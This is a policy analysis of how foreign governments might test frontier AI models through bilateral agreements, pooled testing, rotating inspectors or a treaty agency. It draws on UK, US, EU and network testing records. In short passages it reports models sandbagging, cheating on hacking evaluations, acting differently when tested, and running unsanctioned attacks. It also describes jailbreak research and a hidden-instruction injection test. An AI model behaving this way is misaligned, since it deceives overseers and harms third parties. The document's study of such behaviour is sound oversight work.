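# Giving foreign governments access to frontier AI models: bilateral agreements, pooled testing, rotating inspectors or a treaty agency

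## What foreign access means, and four ways to arrange it

Foreign access to frontier AI models means that one government examines a model built by a company in another country, usually before its release. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few American companies build most of them, so in practice the question is how other governments can test American models. That makes the United States the host state, the country whose law governs the developer. A British or Japanese tester who wants pre-deployment access (access before release) needs the developer to agree and the US government not to object. In September 2026 the White House objected to British government testers seeing new OpenAI and Anthropic models before a US review, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In October, *US reverses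 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped its request for the US review to come first.

The most obvious reason to test a foreign model is to check what others say about it. Developers publish safety results, and the host state may have run its own tests, but neither normally has to show another government how it reached its conclusions. Some developers have reported results only with the safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once someone finds a way around them.

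Testing also gives governments early warning. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, found that two recent models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that tests a closed model in spring therefore has a fair idea of what criminals may be using by autumn, and which of its own systems to repair first.

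### The bodies that test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023, is part of the science ministry and has more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

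The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. It also works through voluntary agreements, which allow for testing in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal departments in September to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". The centre's new name appears in the title of NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the old initials are still in use, even on that page. According to the page, the centre also has the diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and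 unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models and has been able to compel compliance since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), the Commission may request access to a model, including its source code, and a provider that refuses faces a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the unit in charge of the riskiest models is small. The Office's power also comes only from EU law, which binds the companies it covers but places no duty on the US government.

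The fourth body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes the other three. Ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) launched it in November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's role as coordinator. Much of its work concerns method, such as how to choose a benchmark and how to make two laboratories' results comparable.

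### How deep access goes

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Outside testers therefore normally work through an API, which sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers.

The public eventually gets a model with safeguards. The developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. A tester who sees only this version can't easily tell whether the model is unable to help with a weapon or is refusing to. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, or switch off the classifiers. NIST says developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed.

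People mean different things by "access". Some 40 specialists from laboratories, testing organisations and policy bodies met in May 2026 at RUSI, a British security think tank, and RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that no shared working definition exists. The most usable proposal is in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which separates contact with the model, information about it and time to work, then combines the three into ascending Access Levels.

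At AL1 the tester has black-box access, which means they can question the model and read its answers but can't see its internals. The tester also gets the helpful-only version, the option to disable filters, the model's written-out reasoning (its chain of thought), snapshots from earlier in training and a list of the safeguards in place. With these a tester can show that a dangerous ability exists by getting the model to demonstrate it. Showing that an ability is absent is much harder, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and the results depend heavily on the tester's skill in asking. Charnock and colleagues expect testers at this level to find mostly the obvious problems.

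AL2 adds grey-box access, a partial view of the model's inner workings. The tester can read log-probabilities, which express the odds the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text. If a model produces a working attack plan once in 10,000 tries, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can estimate such odds directly from far fewer runs. AL2 also permits fine-tuning, extra training on data the tester chooses. If a modest amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability the model hadn't displayed, the tester has a better idea of the most that a determined misuser could get from the model.

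AL3 is white-box access. The tester can inspect and alter the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working) and training signals, and can read the developer's full internal test reports. This level gives the tester the best chance of catching a model that underperforms on purpose, or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger). The tester doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the work can be done through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. The evidence that AL3 makes testing more powerful comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted it on a closed model.

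All three levels assume that testers get at least 20 business days, the figure in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to the AI Act. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even the lowest level assumes. In a week, testers can run ready-made tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed, and deeper access is of little use without time to use it. During a long testing window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

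The ladder is based on what companies and testers have made public, so a government with a confidential arrangement could have more access than outsiders know. Access can also be classified differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) keeps the black-, grey- and white-box categories but moves helpful-only versions and custom fine-tuning into a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with source code, training data and logs. An agreement that promises "black-box access" may therefore or may not include a version without safeguards, depending on which classification the drafters had in mind.

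Participants at the RUSI meeting worried about models that recognise a test and behave differently during it. They thought testers might need deeper access to get round this, including raw chains of thought and a view of the model's internal representations.

### Access to a model and access to results

A government can also learn about a model by reading someone else's findings instead of testing it. The least informative kind is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the statement METR, an American testing organisation, once received from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A full test report is much more detailed, but its reader still depends on the tester's choices about which version to test, for how many days, and which questions to investigate. If Canada is worried about its power grid and the testers looked at biology, the report won't help much.

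EU law treats access to documents and access to the model separately. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it demand access to the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A demand for model access must be much more specific. Under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission's decision must name the technical means, the components and the time limit, and may also set a minimum connection speed.

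Test results can be dangerous to share, because a report that explains how a tester got past a filter also shows readers how to do it again. In the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's safety institute advises evaluators to be as open as possible about aims and methods, but to withhold details such as weapons-related test data and how successful attacks on safeguards worked. Two governments can therefore both receive results but learn very different amounts, depending on what is withheld from each.

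### One model under four designs

A developer in California might finish training a model eight weeks before its planned release. The Canadian government might want to know whether the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. Twenty business days of testing would take up half of those eight weeks.

| Design | Who signs | Who tests | Where the model stays | Who sees the results | Who can stop it |
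|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | The developer and Canada | Canada's institute | On the developer's servers | Canada and the developer | The developer or the US government |
| Pooled testing | Several institutes, plus the developer | The institutes together, or one for all | On the developer's servers | Every participating institute, within common rules | The developer or the US government |
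| Rotating inspectors | The developer and several governments, with US consent | The experts whose turn it is | On the developer's premises | The inspectors; their governments get a cleared report | The developer or the US government |
| Treaty-based agency | States, including the US | The agency's staff | With the developer or at a secure agency site | The agency; member states get its reports | The US government, by refusing or by leaving the treaty |

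Under a bilateral agreement, the Canadian institute logs in from Ottawa, runs its power-station tests and tells the developer what it found, ideally in time for a fix. Canada chooses what to test but has to negotiate everything else, including its level of access. The agreement does not bind the US government. AISI's dealings with American developers are the main working example.

Pooled testing comes in two forms. In the first, several institutes test the model together and divide the work. Canada might test for risks to power stations, for example, while Singapore tests performance in Asian languages. In the second, one institute tests the model and shares its findings with the others. If Canada only receives the findings, it has no access to the model. The Network has already tried joint testing, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the findings of the Network's first multilateral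 testing exercise at its launch in 2024.

With rotating inspectors, a Canadian engineer would spend some months at the company's offices beside colleagues from, perhaps, France and Japan, and then hand over to the next group. When no Canadian was on the rota, Canada's government would have to trust the inspectors from other countries. The inspectors would use the developer's machines and leave their notes in the building. They would work under managed access, a set of inspection rules that let the company protect its secrets while still showing inspectors what they need to verify. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and background checks as the usual measures for this in other industries.

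Under a treaty-based agency, the host state would be obliged to provide access. The United States would join the treaty and pass any domestic law needed to make developers comply. The agency would then notify the company, test the model and report to its members, including Canada. The company could no longer lawfully refuse, though the US government still could, by violating the treaty or withdrawing under its terms. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the EU can compel developers because they sell in its market, and the host state has made no commitment.

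The four arrangements can overlap. A treaty agency might staff its visits with rotating inspectors, and a pooled scheme might rest on several bilateral agreements. Bilateral agreements and treaties differ in who holds the right to test and against whom, whereas pooling and rotation are mainly ways of organising the testers.

### Three tests for comparing them

Robustness to withdrawal is how well foreign access holds up when the host state wants to end it. Withdrawal covers any act that ends, suspends or delays access, from a private request to a company to formal exit from a treaty. A design is more robust if withdrawing is slow, public or damaging to the host state, and if the foreign government keeps something useful afterwards, such as earlier results or staff who know how to run the tests.

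Leak exposure is the added chance, from giving more parties access, that weights, secrets or dangerous findings reach someone who should not have them. It excludes the existing risk that the developer's own employees leak them. Each kind of information can leak differently. A thief can copy weights as a file, an engineer can leave with a trade secret in memory, and someone may email a dangerous finding to the wrong person.

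Political feasibility is the likelihood that the developer, the host state and the foreign governments would all agree to a design and keep taking part. It can only be judged for a specified depth of access, because a company or government that would accept an agreement at AL1 might refuse the same agreement at AL3.

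## The case for agreements between one developer and one government

Of the four designs, only the bilateral agreement has a three-year record. Two Google DeepMind staff, Isaac and Larter (2025), write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the institute has tested the company's most capable models since it opened in November 2023. The institute also tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before wide release, according to Eastern Eye. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the institute on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

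A bilateral agreement needs only two parties to consent, so testing can start quickly. By early February 2024, three months after its founding, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken on 23 new researchers and begun testing unreleased models. Speed matters because the models change fast. AISI had found that the length of hacking task an AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. At that rate, a model arriving after a two-year negotiation would handle hacking tasks more than 25 times as long as those handled by the models that prompted the talks.

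Supporters can also point to the depth of access. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers attack their safeguards. Whittaker describes this as "deep system access" in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. By July 2026 an AISI team was trying to fool the companies' internal monitors, which watch what AI agents do inside the company and which customers never have access to.

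Personal trust probably explains much of this. The AI Security Institute employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a developer's engineers often know the people who are asking for a model without safeguards. They also know that these people can't fine the company. A committee of ten governments would find it harder to get the same access, partly because the developer would have to vet staff from all ten.

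Findings are easier to keep secret when few parties are involved. When AISI finds a way past a filter, only people at AISI and the developer know about it. Each additional government would bring more staff, more computers and another set of secrecy rules. Two parties can also change their arrangement without consulting anyone else, as AISI and Google DeepMind did in December 2025 when they added joint research to their testing.

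### How Britain got its access

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's AI Security Institute back to that meeting. In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, a larger group of companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. These political promises had no legal force and contained very little detail.

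Britain reached a written understanding with each of the three companies in 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, is mostly about using AI in public services, but in one clause on testing the two sides say they will "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is even looser, since cooperation on risk "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

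Google DeepMind went furthest in December's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), in which it agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also exchange information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The arrangement lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028.

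All three documents are voluntary and not legally binding. None contains a minimum testing period, a level of access, a duty to fix what the testers find, or a rule about what AISI may publish. None defines "priority", which could mean access before the public, access before other testers, or only prompt replies to emails. Britain gives little in return, at least formally. Google DeepMind gets no advantage in bidding for government contracts, and the government makes no financial commitment.

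The working terms are probably set out elsewhere. The OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda refer to partnerships with AISI that already existed, and the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a separate research memorandum between the institute and the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AISI has firmer promises than the published ones. Vague terms do have some advantage, though. A company's lawyers would spend months negotiating a contract that specified days and access levels, and they would try to keep both low. Under the looser agreements, testing began without that delay and expanded as the two sides got used to each other.

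### From an unreleased model to a finding

AISI can't demand a model, so the developer decides whether to offer one, when to offer it and which version to hand over. For example, AISI examined a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 taken before its release.

The institute then runs tests it has mostly built in advance. They cover hacking, chemistry, biology, the model's ability to carry out long tasks as an agent, and the strength of its safeguards. The simpler hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The harder ones use simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, where the model has to chain many steps together as a real attacker would.

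Testers must decide how much computing the model may use on each attempt. A low limit makes a model look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising its limits changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. But long runs take time, and so does repeating each one often enough to trust the average. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the estimate has settled and directs the remaining effort to where the result is still uncertain.

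Somebody also has to read what the model did, because a task marked as solved may not have been solved in the way the testers intended. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The opposite problem is sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose. AISI tested ten methods of detecting it in exercises where the right answer was known.

A red team tests the safeguards by playing the attacker. In February 2026 it published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The method worked even against the best-defended systems.

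The developer's schedule determines how long all this takes. The three memoranda don't entitle AISI to more than the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can advise a company to fix a flaw or wait, but it cannot delay a release. AISI says it also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and it publishes part of what it learns.

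### What the tests have found

Tests of hacking ability have produced the clearest results. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better at multi-step attacks than earlier models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI estimated that downloadable models were six to ten months behind closed ones through most of 2025, before the gap narrowed to four to seven months.

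Other tests concern what models do without being asked. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. A company might not want a government to publish such a finding about its product.

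Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, say AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says the aim is to work with developers to fix such flaws before many people use the system.

Some of this didn't need an agreement. Anyone can download an open model, and anyone with an account can run capture-the-flag challenges on a released one. A foreign government without an agreement could reproduce a fair part of AISI's hacking results a few weeks after launch. It couldn't get the snapshots, the versions with filters removed or the internal monitors, and it wouldn't have the chance to report a flaw while the developer could still fix it quietly. The dozens of vulnerabilities are the best evidence that this extra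 access is worth having, but they are also the hardest to check, because neither side will publish the details of an attack that might still work.

### What the host government gets

The American institute, CAISI, has similar agreements with five developers. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan.

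The agreements cover tests before and after release. Their published terms, including those on weakened safeguards and classified testing, are more specific than Britain's. Evaluators from across the US government can also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

The classified setting is an advantage. A weapons laboratory can check whether a model's answer about a warhead or a pathogen is correct, but its experts may be unable to enter the question on an ordinary company server because the question itself may be secret. The British memoranda have no clause on classified testing, though AISI may still do some. Its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Still, an American company can more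 easily share secret work with its own government than with a foreign one.

A second difference is that the US administration renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when its priorities changed, and no foreign government has shown that it can do the same. Britain's position depends on being useful and pleasant to work with, while CAISI is part of the government that writes the laws the companies must follow and buys a good deal of their software.

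The American and British governments have their own memorandum, in which they promise to advance the partnership between their institutes. The relevant clause in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers measurement methods, understanding of the most advanced models and staff exchanges. The United States does not promise in that clause to stay out of Britain's dealings with developers.

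### Access by law in the EU

A government can also give itself a legal right of access to models, as the EU has done in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. The relationship is still between one developer and one public authority, but the developer no longer chooses whether to grant access.

On paper, the right covers deeper access than anything Britain has published. The Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools", which the Commission spelled out in a draft implementing regulation in March 2026. According to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the draft listed the weights, the machines that host the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants strong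 enforcement and welcomed the list.

Under the draft, the Commission could also tell a provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. A developer who reads the testers' questions learns what they are looking for and could adjust the model to suit. In a serious case the Commission could act before opening formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the European market.

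Uuk also found gaps in the draft. It set no minimum length for an evaluation and did not require the Commission to publish its findings. It also gave no explicit right to a version of the model without safeguards, and without one, much of the rest could be of little use.

The implementing rules that followed let the Commission set the length of an evaluation in each decision, so whether the period matches a model's complexity, as Uuk requested, is up to the Commission. A legal right to inspect weights is also of little use without staff who know how to examine them, and the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small.

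Developers will probably share less with a regulator like the AI Office than with a research institute like AISI, mainly because the AI Office can fine them. If an engineer volunteers an embarrassing test result to AISI, the company may get help with the problem, whereas giving the same result to the AI Office may hand over evidence against the company. Lawyers will therefore want to approve each answer and will tend to send only what the law requires.

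A developer that submits information to the Commission also has to consider who else may eventually read it. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the provider, and the draft gave complainants a chance to comment before the Commission closed a case. The draft also contained rules on access to the file, with protection for business secrets. A conversation with AISI does not create a file of this kind.

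AISI's reluctance to mandate requirements suggests it sees the value of this difference. But the argument rests more on incentives than on any documented case of a developer showing AISI something and hiding it from Brussels. Voluntary access can also be shallow. When METR examined OpenAI's o3 in 2025 with the company's cooperation, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results.

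The law could set the minimum access a company must give, and companies could voluntarily give more. But a company that does so may worry that the law will soon require the extra access.

### A tester without rights

Critics of the British arrangement usually start with AISI's lack of a legal right to any model. In 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a UK Parliament committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering a statute.

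The lack of a legal right is a real weakness, but a British statute would fix only part of it. A statute would help against a company that simply lost interest. It would probably make companies somewhat less candid, though, for the reasons that apply to the AI Office, and it would bind only those that want to do business in Britain. It also wouldn't bind the US government. If the US government told a developer to hold a model back and Britain fined the developer for obeying, the developer would most likely side with its home government.

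In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. The passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee the next day, and those in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), concern self-improving AI and the limits of current safety techniques. The directors do not ask for a right of access in any of these passages.

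The letter is indirectly relevant to access. If, as the directors wrote, there is "no reliable evidence" that today's techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems, a government has more reason to examine those systems early and less reason to depend on an invitation. Burnham's principles for a G20 agreement in 2027 include independent verification of AI development, which would require some access to developers. The Straits Times' report doesn't mention who would do the verifying or under what authority.

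Dependence on goodwill is a slightly different complaint, because a developer can stop cooperating even when no government interferes. The White House's request in September 2026 interrupted access for 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

The usual reply is that developers have reasons to cooperate. They get free expert testing, and a government's findings carry more weight with customers than a company's praise of itself. Isaac and Larter call outside partnerships an important part of how Google DeepMind evaluates its models. This self-interest has kept access going for three years, but it is weakest when a launch is urgent or the company suspects that the results will be bad, which is when an outside test would be most useful.

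### A tester with a supplier to please

An institute that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Its testers might pick a question they know the company is comfortable with, soften a sentence, or delay publication until after the launch. These are more likely than outright falsification, and they would leave little evidence.

The British government has other reasons to stay on good terms with the developers. AISI is part of the science ministry, which signed the memoranda. These are largely about bringing the developers' products and investment to Britain. Google will explore a version of Gemini for government departments, and OpenAI may take part in the government's AI Growth Zones. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that a government that depends on a developer's tools may favour that developer in policy decisions.

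People also move between the two sides. Sunak, who created the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviews such appointments agreed that he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. The familiarity that gets AISI its deep access also makes outsiders uneasy, and it's hard to see how AISI could keep that access without causing some unease.

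AISI's defenders can point to what it has published. It reported GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation, cheating in every hacking evaluation and, most awkwardly, an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of AISI's own tests. Its directors then told the prime minister that current safety techniques have significant limitations. This record shows that AISI isn't timid, but it doesn't settle the matter, because nobody outside can count the findings AISI kept to itself or toned down. A written right to publish, after a fixed period for the developer to make repairs, would reassure people more than further reports of this kind, but the published memoranda don't include one.

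### Everyone else

Britain can offer a developer a strong technical team, a large public sector to sell to and a well-known name in the field. Kenya or Chile can't offer as much and would presumably get worse terms, if a company agreed to talk to them at all. Even among countries with agreements, the terms would differ according to what each could offer. And a company can't, by definition, give every country "priority" access.

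A country with no access to frontier models loses little when Britain gets some through its agreements, and may gain from it. AISI gives away its testing software, which other national institutes already use. In May 2026 Australia signed a memorandum with Britain under which the two governments will share information on emerging capabilities and how to test for them, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation the following month.

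However, the partners receive AISI's knowledge and not the model itself, so Australia can't ask the model a question that AISI didn't think of. Britain also has to be careful about what it passes on, since a developer that shared something in confidence with a few people in London may not want the Australian government to see it.

Giving every interested government its own agreement wouldn't work for long either. If 30 governments each wanted 20 business days with a model that its developer planned to release in eight weeks, they would all have to test at the same time. The developer would need staff to support 30 teams, many of them running nearly the same hacking and biology tests, and would have to reconcile 30 reports before launch. A company might accept that for three or four governments, but with more, it would have good reason to ask them to test together.

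## The case for pooled testing by a network of safety institutes

Thirty governments that want to know how well a new model can hack need only one or two good tests between them, as long as they have enough trust in the people who ran them.

In a pool, each institute could concentrate on what it does best. AISI already has simulated networks for hacking tests, so Kenya would have little reason to build its own. But a British tester who doesn't speak Kiswahili can't judge whether a model's safeguards work in that language. If ten institutes each cover the fields and languages they know, they can test far more in 20 business days than any of them could alone.

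Common rules would also make results comparable. If one government reports that a model solved 90% of a set of problems and another reports 96%, nobody can tell without shared settings and logs whether the developer improved the model between the tests or the governments ran the test differently.

Small states probably have the most to gain from pooled testing. As a member of a pool, Kenya could put its own questions to a model on the same terms as Japan. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend that countries with no frontier developer of their own pool capability regionally and negotiate guarantees of access, and a testing pool could offer some of both.

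### The Network so far

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the obvious body to organise pooled testing. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed its founding statement and were potential members, but that September the US government named Kenya as the last member for the time being. The ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and adopted a mission statement, in which they described themselves as "technical organisations" and promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

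At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the Network's name and added "measurement". The UK government explained the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The narrower focus may have made it easier for the United States to stay, but it moved the Network further from a joint right to examine models.

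The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), is for outside testers who use existing tests that a computer can grade. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, most questions about AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or the interpretation of results. These are the areas where a government with three weeks to examine an unreleased model would want help.

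The guidance does contain a useful rule on comparability. Testers should always grade answers the same way, but they can sometimes vary the prompts. If the aim is to measure a model's best performance, a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another, and requiring everyone to use it would make the results less informative.

### Three joint exercises

In their first exercise, the members learned how much such details matter. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, to see whether they would get the same results from the same tests. They knew that two of the three tests, on school mathematics and reading, were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

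The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that in the pilot, Singapore's first score for the model in mathematics was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

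The teams' scores on the reading test, which included questions with no answer, still differed after debugging. The Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic. None of these scores is wrong, but a minister who saw only one would think it more precise than it was. The teams discussed registering their methods before future tests so that such choices would be visible from the start.

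The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led it and ran the tests on two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, covering ten languages including English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks.

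The most useful results concerned the grading. A third AI model graded every answer, and then people who spoke the language checked the grades. They disagreed with the automated grader on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Typically, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information, and the grader had passed the answer because of the warning. A team with no Japanese speakers could not have noticed this.

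Differences in national law also complicated the testing. Canadian reviewers pointed out that one prompt meant to test respect for copyright was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The same answer could fail in one member country and be acceptable in another.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money elsewhere. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These low rates partly reflect incompetence rather than unsafe behaviour, because an agent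 could also fail by refusing or botching a harmless task. In English, botched harmless tasks were common, at around 30%.

Britain led a second strand on hacking, in which AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models through 119 challenges. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could read and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), led to almost no additional successes. Later testers could save money by keeping the lower limit, although the result may not hold for stronger models. The teams also found that faults in the test environment had hindered the agents on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

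Joint reporting can also produce contradictory accounts of the same tests. Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse at hacking when the testers raised the randomness setting, while Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports that Model F got worse and Model E was unaffected.

No published exercise has used a model that was known to be unreleased. Anyone could download the models used in the first two exercises and both models in the hacking strand. The only uncertain case is the fraud strand, where Seah and colleagues anonymised two closed models, one used as an agent and one as a grader. They cite the developers' statements about the models' languages, which suggests the models were already on sale, and they mention no early access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked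 for a later exercise and had found none by October 2026.

The Network has shown that ten governments can test models together, but mostly models they could use without asking a developer for permission. It hasn't yet had to persuade a developer to give ten institutes access at once.

### What pairs of governments have done

The United States and Britain have gone further. In autumn 2024, US AISI (since renamed CAISI) and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They published their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the following month. The tests were joint in a fairly loose sense. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called them parallel and quoted the institutes' description of them as "separate but complementary tests".

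The two institutes repeated the arrangement with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Each ran its own tests on hacking and software development, and the American institute also tested biology. They helped each other with methods and interpretation, and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the launch. Experts from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, reviewed records of the model's actions in the American hacking tests.

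The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so the testers spent part of their limited time working around its errors. They warned that more time would have allowed clearer conclusions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also got noticeably different results on hacking. The table gives the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Hacking tasks | o1 | Best comparison model |
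|---|---|---|
| American test: 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| British test: tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| British test: tasks at the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity | 46% | 46% |

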